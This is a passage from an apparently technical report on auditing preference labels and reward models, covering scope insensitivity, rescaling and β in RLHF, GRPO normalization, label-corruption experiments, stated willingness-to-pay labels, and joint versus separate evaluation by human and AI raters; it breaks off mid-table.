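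Each rater should see only one version, as in an external scope test, partly because the order of the versions can change the result. In experiments with 2,931 people, Geiser (2022), in *Reluctance to Downplay Harm*, found that participants condemned two offenses more equally when they judged the worse one first, apparently because they were reluctant to play down the lesser one. A rater who scores several scenarios should get the low number in all of them or the high number in all of them. Otherwise she can compare 400 diners in one scenario with 4 patients in the next.

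The rater then moves to a new page, from which she cannot go back, and answers follow-up questions like the economists' about how many people would fall ill, how ill they would be, and how likely this was. Her answers help to show whether she missed the number or doubted that a canteen could make so many people ill. The auditor should keep her in the main analysis either way, because people may forget one number more often than another, and excluding those who forget would then leave groups that are no longer comparable.

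Another group of raters should read a version in which the number stays at 40 but the rice causes permanent kidney damage. If scores rise with severity but not with the number of diners, raters are neglecting numbers in particular. If neither change affects the scores, the problem is more likely to be the scale or the raters' attention.

The test needs more raters than most labeling projects assign to a single item. For two groups, the number required in each is

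n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a difference of 5, n = 2 × 7.84 × 25 = 392. Three versions therefore need about 1,180 raters. With the 100 raters of PluriHarms split into two groups, an auditor could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points.

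Having each rater score more scenarios reduces the number of raters needed. If each rater scores ten scenarios, and her scores for any two of them correlate at 0.3, the variance of her average is 37% of that of a single score, so about 145 raters per group are enough. Using ten scenarios also makes the result less likely to depend on something specific to rice.

As with the economists' tests, how to interpret a flat result depends on its margin of error, which is about 3.5 points with 392 raters per group. With that margin, an observed difference of 1 point rules out a true difference of 5 points, but an observed difference of 3 points does not. The auditor should report the result as points per tenfold increase in victims rather than as a scope elasticity. An elasticity would require a score of 80 to mean twice as much harm as a score of 40, which a rating scale does not guarantee.

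The same texts can test a reward model, but the raw scores for the 4-diner and 400-diner prompts aren't comparable, because training under the Bradley-Terry model fixes only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. The auditor can instead score two fixed responses to each prompt, one that approves the rice and one that says to throw it away, and check whether the gap between their scores widens with the number of diners. He can estimate how much of any change is noise by making edits that shouldn't matter, such as renaming the canteen.

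### Ceilings and correct flat responses

Raters who respond strongly to the number of victims can look insensitive to it if many of their ratings hit the top of the scale. Suppose their ratings for 4, 40 and 400 victims would average 90, 110 and 130 on a scale with no upper limit, with a standard deviation of 25. On a scale that stops at 100, everyone who would have gone higher gives 100, and the averages fall to about 84, 94 and 99. The difference between 4 and 40 victims shrinks from 20 points to about 10, and the difference between 40 and 400 shrinks from 20 to about 4, so an auditor who tested only 40 and 400 victims would find almost no sensitivity to magnitude.

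The risk that ratings reach the top of the scale is greatest for the most alarming prompts, which are also the ones a safety team is most likely to test. PluriHarms increases this risk by placing child trafficking at 100 without saying how many children are involved, so a rater can't give a higher score to a request involving more of them. A pilot can identify scenarios whose least severe version scores around 30 to 50, which leaves room for the more severe versions to score higher. The auditor should also report how many raters in each group gave the maximum score.

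Some labels serve a purpose for which they should stay the same however large the potential harm is. A model should refuse to help a user poison one neighbor or a whole street, so a label that records whether to refuse should be the same in both cases. The scale in *It's Just a Small Weapon* similarly gives every refusal a 1, whatever the user asked for, because it measures the harm that the response itself delivers. Labels that don't vary with quantity become a problem when a developer uses them for decisions that depend on quantity, such as which failures to fix first or how much risk to accept in exchange for a useful answer.

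Some moral judgments may also depend less on amounts than others do. Rottman and Young (2019) argue that people judge violations of purity, such as acts they find disgusting or degrading, largely by what the acts reveal about character, and so can pay little attention to outcomes. If so, labels for food poisoning might change with the amount of harm even when labels for sexual content don't, and the auditor should test the two separately.

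Philosophers disagree about whether harms add up across people. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) discusses Alastair Norcross's observation that most people consider one premature death worse than five million moderate headaches, or any other number of them. A rater who holds this view can reasonably score any number of headaches below one death. But she can still agree that a thousand headaches are worse than ten, so the view justifies scores that level off as the number of cases grows, but not giving 4 and 400 cases of food poisoning the same score.

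An auditor can avoid much of this ambiguity by asking each rater both whether the model should have given the response and how much total harm would follow if the user acted on it. With the canteen's rice, nearly everyone should answer no to the first question in all three versions, but the harm estimates should rise with the number of diners.

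## Working out what each bias does to the trained model

A bias in the labels affects users only if it changes what the trained model writes. Some large biases have almost no effect, while some small ones change which response the model favors. An auditor can tell them apart by following a biased score through the last stage of RLHF.

### Overstated values

The penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point in that stage is a number β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the ideal result of this training:

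π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model gives response y to a certain prompt, r(y) is the response's score, and π(y) is the probability after training. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, this means that

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r_A − r_B)/β).

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, A scores 1 point higher, and β is 1. After training, A is exp(1) ≈ 2.7 times as likely as B, so the model writes A 73% of the time. Now suppose raters overstate every value by a factor of 2, which doubles the score difference to 2. The model then writes A 88% of the time. Keeping the original scores and halving β would have the same result. In general, multiplying every score by k has the same effect as dividing β by k, because the formula contains only the ratio r/β.

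Uniform overstatement therefore never changes which response scores higher, but it moves the model further from its starting point, toward text for which the scores are less reliable. A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the one that works best will cancel this effect, even without knowing the bias exists.

Overstating one feature more than another does more damage than overstating both equally. Suppose a warning should be worth 2 points and a direct answer 3, so the direct response should win by 1. If raters double the value of the warning, the cautious response wins by 4 − 3 = 1. With β at 1, the probability of the direct response falls from 73% to 27%. Changing β can't fix this, since a lower β only makes the model more cautious.

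Overstatement can also vary by topic. Suppose raters triple every value on medical prompts but rate legal prompts accurately. The best response to each prompt still scores highest, but when two responses truly differ by 1 point, the model picks the better one 95% of the time in medicine and 73% in law. If the model can't improve at both, training will favor medicine.

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so improving one answer can worsen another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out pairs while training a model by direct preference optimization. The average fell, but the loss rose on 27% of the pairs. They interpret this as a trade-off between prompts, though some of the increases may be failures to generalize.

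When different raters handle different topics, an auditor can't easily tell whether a topic invites overstatement or its raters overstate everything. Assigning prompts to raters at random avoids this problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, show a related problem with labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. When the helpfulness labels covered only one type of prompt and the harmlessness labels only another, all three of their reward models scored below 55% with the prompt types swapped, where guessing would score 50%.

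### Compressed magnitudes

Scope insensitivity compresses the differences between large and small harms. Suppose raters score a harm by the base-10 logarithm of the number of people hurt, so 10 people count as 1 and 10,000 count as 4. The score always rises with the number of people hurt, so raters still correctly prefer a response that hurts 10 people to one that hurts 10,000.

Scope insensitivity becomes a problem when a developer has to choose between models. Suppose Model A prevents one harm that would affect 10,000 people, and Model B prevents five harms that would each affect 10 people.

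| | Prevented by Model A | Prevented by Model B | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 10,000 | 5 × 10 = 50 | A |
| Logarithm of headcount | 4 | 5 × 1 = 5 | B |

Model A protects 200 times as many people, but the logarithmic scores favor Model B. Training averages scores across prompts in the same way, so it too would favor B if the model couldn't learn to prevent all six harms.

Milder compression might not change the choice. If the score is proportional to the headcount raised to the power E, where E is the scope elasticity, Model A wins when 10,000^E is greater than 5 × 10^E, which is true when E is above about 0.23. An elasticity of 0.44, as in the wilderness survey, would preserve the right choice, but the bird study's 0.02 would not.

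Compression can also reverse a choice between two responses to the same prompt if their consequences are uncertain. Suppose one response will certainly injure 100 people, while another has a 10% chance of injuring 10,000 and otherwise injures one. The second injures about 1,000 people on average, but its average logarithmic harm is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.4, compared with 2 for the first. A model trained on these scores would therefore choose the second response. This happens only if raters compress each outcome before averaging. If they average the injuries first and then compress, the first response scores 2 and the second scores 3, so they correctly choose the first.

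Some compression is useful. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Wang, Nagpal and colleagues consider two responses that raters prefer to a reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. A person would hardly notice the difference if the reference is already good, but with β at 1, training on Bradley-Terry scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by ten. They flattened the scores above the reference, which reduced this factor to about 1.01. In their experiments, models trained on the flattened scores did better on helpfulness and harmlessness, according to AI judges. Scope insensitivity, however, flattens differences among the most harmful responses rather than among good ones.

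### Why choice frequency does not measure importance

If raters choose a spelling fix 99% of the time and a correction to dangerous medical advice equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives both the same score gap, ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 points. A medical question on which raters split 60 to 40 gets a gap of only 0.4, even if lives depend on the answer, so training would treat the spelling fix as 11 times as important.

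How often raters choose one response over another depends on how large the difference is compared with how much their judgments vary, so they can be almost unanimous about a trivial improvement. These frequencies would measure how much an improvement matters only if judgments varied by the same amount on every pair. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) points out that developers mostly can't verify such assumptions. Even if disagreement followed a consistent rule, developers would need to know it in advance to infer values from frequencies.

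Scores can also be wrong when they combine choices from people with different values. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, accept that repeated choices by one person who follows the Bradley-Terry model would eventually reveal her values, up to a constant. But suppose 60% of users prefer A by 2 points and 40% prefer B by 8. The first group picks A 88% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins 53% of comparisons and gets the higher score, even though B is better by 2 points on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no training method achieves the best average in every case.

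### What ordinal labels cannot identify

Whitfill and Slocum prove a more basic limit on ordinal labels, which record only which response is better. No algorithm that uses only these labels can find the best model for every possible preference and every set of available models.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical prompt, Model 2 gives the better answer to a spelling prompt, and they are otherwise identical. Ana and Ben agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so they produce identical labels. But Ana cares more about the medical prompt and prefers Model 1, while Ben cares more about the spelling prompt and prefers Model 2. Because their labels are identical, the algorithm must return the same model to both, which is the wrong model for one of them. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because those would be identical too.

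The theorem assumes that the labels express one developer's preferences, so the problem doesn't come from disagreement among raters. It also assumes that she can compare any two models and that her preferences satisfy the usual consistency conditions of decision theory. Finally, it assumes that no available model answers both prompts well. If one did, Ana and Ben would both want it, and the labels would identify it.

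The theorem shows that ordinal labels can fail, but not how often they do. In a test where two models differed on only three prompts, Whitfill and Slocum found that direct preference optimization on ordinal labels selected the rater's preferred model 83% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues explain why there may be no model that does well on every prompt. Suppose a model can either double-check its work or answer directly. On nine easy questions, checking wastes the reader's time and loses 1 point each. On a tenth, harder question, it prevents an error worth 100 points. Direct answers get the better label on nine of the ten questions, but checking is better by 91 points overall. A model that can't recognize the hard question in advance has to either check all ten answers or check none.

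Zhao and colleagues tested part of this argument by using Gemini 2.0 Pro as the rater on 50 math and reasoning questions. For each question, it compared two correct answers, only one of which included backtracking, or going back to reconsider an earlier step. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases. That preference is reasonable when both answers are correct, but training on it would discourage backtracking on questions where it prevents errors. They also prove that even unlimited, error-free ordinal labels can leave a model far from the best one available, and that the worst-case loss grows with the number of strategies the model can choose from.

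### Training methods that discard magnitude

Accurate magnitudes in the reward model don't help if the training method removes them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average score from each score, and divides the result by the scores' standard deviation. If every score is k times too large, the differences from the average and the standard deviation are too, so k cancels.

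The division also removes differences in importance between prompts. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two responses per prompt, only the sign of the score difference remains. The higher-scoring response gets +1 and the other gets −1, whether the gap is 10 people or 10,000. In the headcount example, the five small harms would outweigh the large one by 5 to 1, even if the reward model counted every victim correctly.

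Developers can leave out the division. In experiments with a Bradley-Terry-style reward, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, from 48.7% to 52.6%. The paper attributes the gain to no longer magnifying small, unreliable differences, so the result doesn't show that the restored magnitudes reflected importance. When the rewards are only right-or-wrong marks, leaving out the division can't restore information about importance. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the size of a prompt's update then depends on how evenly the model's answers split between right and wrong, with or without the division.

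### Wu's corruption experiment

Random labeling mistakes also compress the score gaps between responses. Suppose raters prefer one response 99% of the time, and someone flips 10% of the labels at random. The observed share falls to 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 89.2%, and the score gap shrinks from 4.6 to 2.1. A 60% preference falls only to 58%, and its gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.32. The same response still wins in both cases, so a test that checks only which response wins will miss most of the change.

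Wu measured this effect by training reward models on Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 labeled pairs after flipping up to half of the labels. The reward signal was the average amount by which the preferred response outscored the rejected one on 8,552 untouched test pairs. Flipping 16.3% of the labels halved this signal for a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion required 32.6%. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher, fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%.

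Halving the signal doesn't necessarily halve the benefit of training. If every gap shrank by half, the developer could compensate by halving β. Wu therefore also tested best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The selection depends only on how the responses rank, so rescaling every score equally doesn't affect it. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used the corrupted reward models to select among them, and scored the selected responses with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption increased, and disappeared when half the labels were flipped. The corrupted models' own scores still rose with the number of responses, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

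Wu flipped labels at random in the main experiment, but raters are more likely to make mistakes on close pairs. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the signal almost vanished, whereas flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. The threshold of a sixth to a third corruption may therefore be too optimistic for real mistakes. On the other hand, both reward models were small, and the larger one tolerated more corruption. Wu also didn't run the full reinforcement learning stage.

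### Checks that reveal the damage

Pairwise accuracy is still useful when a developer needs only a ranking. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicts best-of-N results. But Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the language model is likely to write.

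Accuracy is even less informative about a bias that raters share. Wu left the test labels untouched, so flipped training labels could lower accuracy. But if the same raters label both the training and the test pairs, both sets contain their bias, and a reward model that learns it will score well.

| Fault | What accuracy on the same raters' labels shows | More informative check |
|---|---|---|
| Every value overstated equally | No change | Try several values of β and judge the results with new labels |
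| One feature or topic overstated | Little or no change | Compare with labels from informed raters who have something at stake, separately for each feature and topic |
| Magnitudes compressed | No change if the rankings stay the same | Change the number of victims and see whether the reward model's score gap widens |
| Random mistakes | A small drop | Repeat items, and compare score gaps with those from a carefully checked set of labels |

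An auditor can also weight each test pair by importance, so that a medical error counts for more than a spelling error. Whitfill and Slocum did this for a model they had trained on ordinal labels. The model favored the preferred response in 51.1% of pairs when all counted equally, 46.0% when pairs were weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 52.8% when they were weighted by raters' stated willingness to pay. Whether the model looked worse on important pairs depended on who set the weights. An auditor should choose the weights before seeing the results and base them on something other than the labels being tested, such as records of how many people similar errors have harmed.

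These checks on the reward model will not detect any loss of magnitude that GRPO causes later, so the auditor should also run the finished models on a fixed set of prompts with known stakes and add up the harm each model would cause. In the headcount example, this total would show that Model B leaves 10,000 people unprotected, even though it wins on five of the six prompts.

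## Choosing the form of the question

A developer who needs to know how much better one response is can ask the rater directly. Suppose a rater compares two replies to the canteen manager, one that approves the rice and one that says to throw it away. If the question is only which is better, the rater picks the second reply, and training gives her label the same weight as a label given over a typo. The developer could instead let her call the second reply "much better", give the two replies harm scores of 85 and 5, name the most she would pay to get the safer one, or say that she can't judge. These answers differ in how much they show about the size of the difference, how long they take and the errors they are prone to. They also depend on what else the rater can see when she answers.

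### Judging items alone or side by side

Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked 104 students to imagine shopping for dinnerware at a clearance sale. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so it had 31 intact pieces. Some students saw only one set and others saw both, and all stated the most they would pay.

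| | 24 intact pieces | 31 intact pieces and 9 broken ones |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one set | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Students who saw both sets | $29.70 | $32.03 |

Psychologists call judging items one at a time separate evaluation, and judging them side by side joint evaluation. In separate evaluation, students offered $9 less for one set than for another, even though the first set contained everything in the second and more.

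Hsee had proposed an explanation in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), which is that people who see one item rely on the features they can judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 31 is a good number of intact pieces, but they all know that broken saucers are bad. Students who see both sets can tell that 31 is more than 24.

To test this, Hsee asked 112 students what salary they would offer one or both of two programmers. One had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in a special language. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students rated how clear an idea they had of what these figures meant, from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea). They gave 3.7 for how good the grades were and 2.1 for how much experience the programs represented. Students who saw one candidate offered more to the one with better grades. Those who saw both offered slightly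 more to the one with more experience, but that difference was small enough to be chance.

The number of victims is hard to judge on its own for the same reason. A rater knows that two days of vomiting is bad but has no standard for judging whether 40 sick diners is a lot. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) cites a study in which people who saw only one number would donate no more to save 200 polar bears than 100, while people who saw both would donate almost twice as much for 200. The elasticity therefore rose from about 0 to nearly 1. Besides seeing only one quantity, *When Is More Better?* lists two other conditions that make people insensitive to magnitude: the quantity is hard to judge by itself, and the answer comes from feeling rather than calculation. All three conditions are present when a rater scores the harm of a single alarming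 prompt.

Hsee's results have mostly held up. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated three of the 1998 experiments with 403 people and found the reversal in separate evaluation every time. The effects in joint evaluation were weaker. People who compared the two dinnerware sets no longer offered less for the larger one, but their preference for it was only 0.09 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. This may be because the larger set adds only six cups and one saucer, which aren't worth much.

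Asking about one victim before asking about the group seems like an easy way to give people a comparison. Simmons (2013), in *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations*, describes an experiment in which people asked about one needy child offered about as much as other people asked about 20, but people offered more for the 20 if researchers had first asked them about one. Later results conflict. *Potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity* (2023) cites two papers in which the extra question made people more sensitive to numbers, while *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* calls its search for that effect "unsuccessful".

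### What a preference label compares

Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) argue in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* that nearly every judgment uses joint evaluation, separate evaluation or a mixture of the two. A preference label is a mixture, because the rater compares two responses side by side but sees each prompt on its own. If the prompt is about a meal for 4 diners, both responses are about 4 diners, and she never compares that case with one involving 400. Seeing the responses together helps her notice that one is longer or more careful, but not that this prompt matters more than the previous one. To get raters to attend to quantity again, the developer has to put cases from different prompts on one screen and ask which mistake is worse.

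Side-by-side display can also make small differences seem larger than they are. Hsee and Zhang (2004) found that people comparing options overpredict how much the difference will matter to someone who later experiences only one of them. They call this distinction bias. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of their experiments, with mixed results. People overpredicted the effect of a difference in quantity, such as selling 80 or 160 books, but not of a difference in kind.

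A user normally reads one response, so separate evaluation, in which a rater sees one response at a time, may better predict whether the user will like it. A rater who compares a 300-word response with a 400-word one may penalize a difference the user would never notice. Hsee gives the example of a novelist who shows a critic two versions of a book. The critic may recommend the version that readers, who will see only one, would enjoy less. Joint evaluation, in which the rater compares the options, is the better guide to how harms rank, because 400 people falling ill is worse than 4 falling ill whether or not anyone compares the two.

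### Scores, choices and strength of preference

A binary choice is the quickest form to collect, but it doesn't record how much better one response is than the other. Scoring each response takes two judgments instead of one, and in principle the gap between the scores measures that difference. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge each pair of responses. Each rater scored both responses for helpfulness on a five-point scale, then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other.

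When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so a choice can reveal differences that a coarse scale misses. When raters strongly preferred one response, the helpfulness scores differed by 3 or 4 points in 93% of cases. But raters gave both the scores and the preferences with the two responses in front of them, so this agreement mainly shows that they were consistent within a task. It isn't evidence that a 4-point gap on a medical prompt equals a 4-point gap on a spelling prompt.

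Raters agreed only moderately about strength. The raw labels scored 0.49 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The team then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the tenth of pairs on which even these were far apart, which raised agreement to 0.84. Removing labels that disagree is bound to raise agreement, but this filtering also removes contested pairs, which are the ones an auditor most needs to examine.

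Wang and colleagues used preference strength in training by multiplying the penalty for each label by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This is like copying a "much better" label three times. Suppose that, on some type of prompt, 60% of the labels rate the cautious response much better and 40% rate the direct one slightly better. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training counts these as a 60% majority and fits a score gap of 0.41. With the multipliers, the cautious response has a weight of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the direct one 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The effective majority is then 1.8/2.2, or 82%, and the gap is 1.5. When all the labels favor the same response, the multipliers affect only how much each pair counts in training.

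On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, the multipliers raised the overall score from 91.5 to 92.7. Scores rose in safety and difficult chat but fell in reasoning, from 97.9 to 96.0. A model trained on the helpfulness scores alone reached 93.0, so neither form of question has a clear advantage on this test.

RewardBench counts only which response wins, so it can't show whether the magnitudes are right. The researchers chose the 3-to-1 ratio, and nobody asked the raters whether "much better" meant three times as good as "slightly better". Strength ratings may also partly measure confidence, since people in the three-day retest repeated their "much better" choices more often than their "slightly better" ones. A rater can be confident that one response is better even when the difference is trivial.

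### Ties and abstentions

Wang and colleagues wanted raters to look closely for differences between two responses, so they didn't let them call the responses equally good. The only alternative to choosing one was to say that neither was valid. A forced choice may turn a tie into a preference. In ten experiments with 9,187 people, Erlandsson compared ratings of medical aid projects with forced choices between them. People favored projects that helped women over projects that helped men when they had to choose, but not when they rated the projects.

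Erlandsson cites earlier work that explains such results. When people have to pick between two options they rate as equal, they tend to choose the one that is better on the most prominent feature, rather than choosing at random. If that feature is caution, a thousand near-ties will produce a large majority for cautious responses, and the reward model will learn a sizable score gap from differences that raters considered negligible.

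A developer can avoid this by offering "equal" and "can't judge" as separate answers. "Equal" means that the rater sees little or no difference, while "can't judge" gives no information about the size of the difference and often means that the rater lacks expertise or an opinion.

Too many abstentions can leave too little data. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models which of two values mattered more and let them answer "equal" or "depends". The models gave one of these answers 48% to 100% of the time. The remaining answers were more informative than forced ones. For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing abstentions raised the correlation between its stated ranking of values and the ranking implied by its forced choices in concrete dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the models could also abstain in the dilemmas, so few definite choices remained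 that the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

These results come from AI models, and paid human raters may abstain less, but a given abstention rate reduces precision equally for both. If 70% of 1,000 answers are abstentions, the margin of error is 1.8 times as wide for the remaining 300, which are probably the easiest cases. An auditor should report the abstention rate for each topic, since a high rate on contested prompts is itself a finding.

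### Stated willingness to pay

The most ambitious attempt to collect magnitudes is CardinalPrefs, Whitfill and Slocum's dataset of over 25,000 stated amounts. Their five raters were undergraduates and freelancers who earned about $15 an hour, plus bonuses for agreeing with one another. Some labels used another unit, with values stated relative to a reference improvement that counts as 1.

Raters reported that naming an amount added roughly 6% to 10% to the time they spent on each pair, though nobody seems to have timed them. At that rate, naming amounts for 10,000 pairs would add about as much time as collecting 600 to 1,000 more binary labels.

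Instead of inferring score gaps from choices, Whitfill and Slocum trained on the amounts directly, by penalizing the squared difference between the model's score gap and the rater's stated amount w:

(r_better − r_worse − w)².

If a rater would pay $5 for one improvement and $1 for another, the penalty is lowest when the gap for the first is five times the gap for the second. The dollar amounts make it possible to compare improvements on different prompts, which ordinal labels cannot do, according to the paper's impossibility theorem.

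As a check on the data, a model trained on amounts and a model trained on choices each predicted the amounts for pairs they had not seen. The model trained on amounts had 56% lower squared error, so the stated amounts contain a pattern that choices alone don't reveal. But the same five people supplied the training and test labels, so that pattern could include a shared habit of overpricing polite responses. Raters agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of pairs that several of them judged.

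The three-prompt test comes closer to measuring what a developer wants. Raters compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so it was feasible to ask which model they preferred overall. Over 401 comparisons, training on amounts selected the rater's preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for training on binary labels.

The two methods selected different models in only 48 of the 401 comparisons. Training on amounts was right in 44 of these and training on binary labels in 16. These counts add up to more than 48 because either choice counted as right when the rater was indifferent, which implies 12 such cases. In the other 36, training on amounts led to the preferred model 32 times and training on binary labels 4 times.

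This result is strong but has two limits. The same rater supplied the amounts and the overall verdict, so the test shows that her answers were consistent with each other but doesn't show that she would pay those amounts. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which tends to make an effect look larger than it is.

One simulation used exact magnitudes from an existing reward model instead of from people. Responses had a 50% higher average reward after training on these magnitudes than after training on binary labels. This suggests how valuable magnitudes could be if raters reported them without error.

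With the real amounts, the gains were smaller. The table shows how often each model favored the response that the rater preferred.

| Measure on new pairs | Trained on binary labels | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs count equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, according to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
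| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The model trained on amounts did better on substance and worse on style, as it should if raters care more about substance. The row with Claude's weights is the fairest test of importance, because the row above it takes its weights from the same raters who supplied the training data. A 3-point gain is modest, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these figures. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 3.8% to 5.9%.

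The size of the benefit also depended heavily on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, training on amounts raised the first measure from 50% to 65%. At 0.25, both methods scored 34%, worse than chance. Training on amounts did at least as well on the first three measures at every setting, but a developer couldn't predict from these results how much it would help.

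### Whether unpaid amounts are good enough

Whitfill and Slocum justify using amounts people state but don't pay by citing the meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues for the claim that paid and unpaid valuations are "not majorly dissimilar". The median gap in that meta-analysis supports the claim, but the mean gap, which is much larger, does not. Schmidt and Bijmolt found a smaller average gap for consumer products, which are more like chatbot answers than public goods such as clean rivers are. Neither meta-analysis covers how people price AI responses.

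Average exaggeration matters less here than in a survey about the value of a river, because Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes any exaggeration that multiplies all her answers by the same factor. It doesn't remove uneven exaggeration. If a rater says $2 for a style fix and $6 for a medical correction, but would really pay $2 and $3, no rescaling can recover the true ratio. Murphy and colleagues found larger overstatement in studies with larger stated values. If the same is true within one person's answers, her largest amounts are the most exaggerated. To justify using amounts that raters don't actually pay, a developer would need evidence that people exaggerate the value of all improvements by the same factor.

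Raters price answers to other people's questions. Real payment would not help with this, and might make it worse by reminding raters that they don't need the answers. The question should therefore specify whose money and whose problem raters should consider.

Whitfill and Slocum also did not run a scope test. Their example of a high amount is 6.34, for a proper answer instead of a spreadsheet error code, and their example of a low one is 0.13, for a more formal and informative explanation of the nuclear family. The raters clearly distinguished a useless response from a slightly weaker one, but these differ in kind, and nobody varied only the number of people affected. Asking for amounts of money does not prevent scope insensitivity, since shoppers in the bird study also answered in dollars. Before using such amounts to rank safety failures, a developer should ask separate groups to put a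 price on correcting the canteen advice for 4, 40 and 400 diners.

### AI models as raters

The difference between separate and joint evaluation also appears in AI models, at least when they rate money. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg asked nine chat models to rate, from −50 to +50, how it would feel to win or lose amounts from £0.20 to £12. They fitted a curve in which the rating is proportional to the amount raised to a power, and the exponent can be read like a scope elasticity.

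When the models rated each amount in a separate prompt, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, so a tenfold increase in money multiplied the rating by between 1.02 and 2.3. Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated all the amounts together in one list. Their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so a tenfold increase multiplied the rating by 7 to 10.

A list lets the model compare amounts, but it also changes the format of the answer, and either could explain the rise. Marks and Vollberg therefore had the two models rate amounts one by one with their own earlier ratings in view. The average exponents were about 0.34 to 0.56, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the same models without that history. The answer format was the same with and without the history, so comparison probably accounts for at least part of the change. In a second experiment, on stock price movements, the exponents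 again rose, from 0.26 to 0.43 for movements rated alone to 0.52 to 0.68 with history and 0.98 to 0.99 in a list.

The models rated how they themselves would feel about money, which isn't what a developer asks of an AI judge. A judge that scores harm might be more sensitive to numbers than these models were, or less sensitive. The developer can easily test this by having the judge score the 4-, 40- and 400-diner versions in separate prompts and then together in one prompt.

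A drawback of rating in lists is that a model can spread its ratings across whatever range the list covers. It would probably rate £12 much lower in a list that runs up to £1,200 than in one that runs from £0.20 to £12. Harm scores from different lists are comparable only if the lists cover a similar range, so the developer should put the same few reference cases in every list, including one very mild and one very severe.

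The models had less trouble with magnitude when they chose between two options. Five of the nine took a gamble at least 94% of the time when its expected value was higher than a sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. GPT-4o mini, an older model, took the gamble on 54% of trials even when its expected value was lower. Because results differ between models, a developer who changes the judge model has to repeat the test.

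Consistent choices don't prove that the strengths of preference inferred from them mean much outside the test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings of outcomes, including numbers of lives saved, to the choices of seven models. The rankings predicted 94% of new choices. But the models' essays and translations were no better when they were told that good work would win funding for an outcome they ranked high than when it would do so for one they ranked low. An AI judge's consistency is therefore a reason to trust the order in which it ranks cases, but the sizes of the gaps between its scores still need to be checked against something external.

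### Matching the form to the decision

The form of the question should follow from the decision that the labels will inform.

| Decision | Form of question | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
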